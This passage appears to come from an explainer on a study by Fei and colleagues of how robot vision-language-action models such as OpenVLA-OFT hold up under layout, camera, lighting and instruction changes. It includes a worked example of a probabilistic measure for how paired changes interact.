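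Fei and colleagues also split the layout changes into two kinds. Adding other objects to the scene barely affected five of the models, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. They take this as evidence that the models had memorized where the target usually is. The results fit that explanation, but a moved target also requires a different arm movement, so some failures may be due to control.

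Rewording the instruction had little effect largely because the models ignored the instruction. When Fei and colleagues removed it, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots often still went for the original object.

For pairs of changes, Fei and colleagues define a measure of interaction that differs from adding up the losses:

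Δ = P(A and B | success) − P(A | success) × P(B | success).

Let A and B be two changes, such as a new camera position and new lighting, with the four combinations (neither, A, B and both) equally common. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time with neither change, 60% with A, 80% with B and 50% with both. Its success rate falls by 30 points with A, 10 with B and 40 with both, so the two effects add up. But Δ is zero only when success with both changes is 60 × 80 ÷ 90 = 53.3%, so here it is slightly negative, which counts as a harmful interaction. Two studies could therefore disagree about whether the same factors interact just because they define interaction differently.
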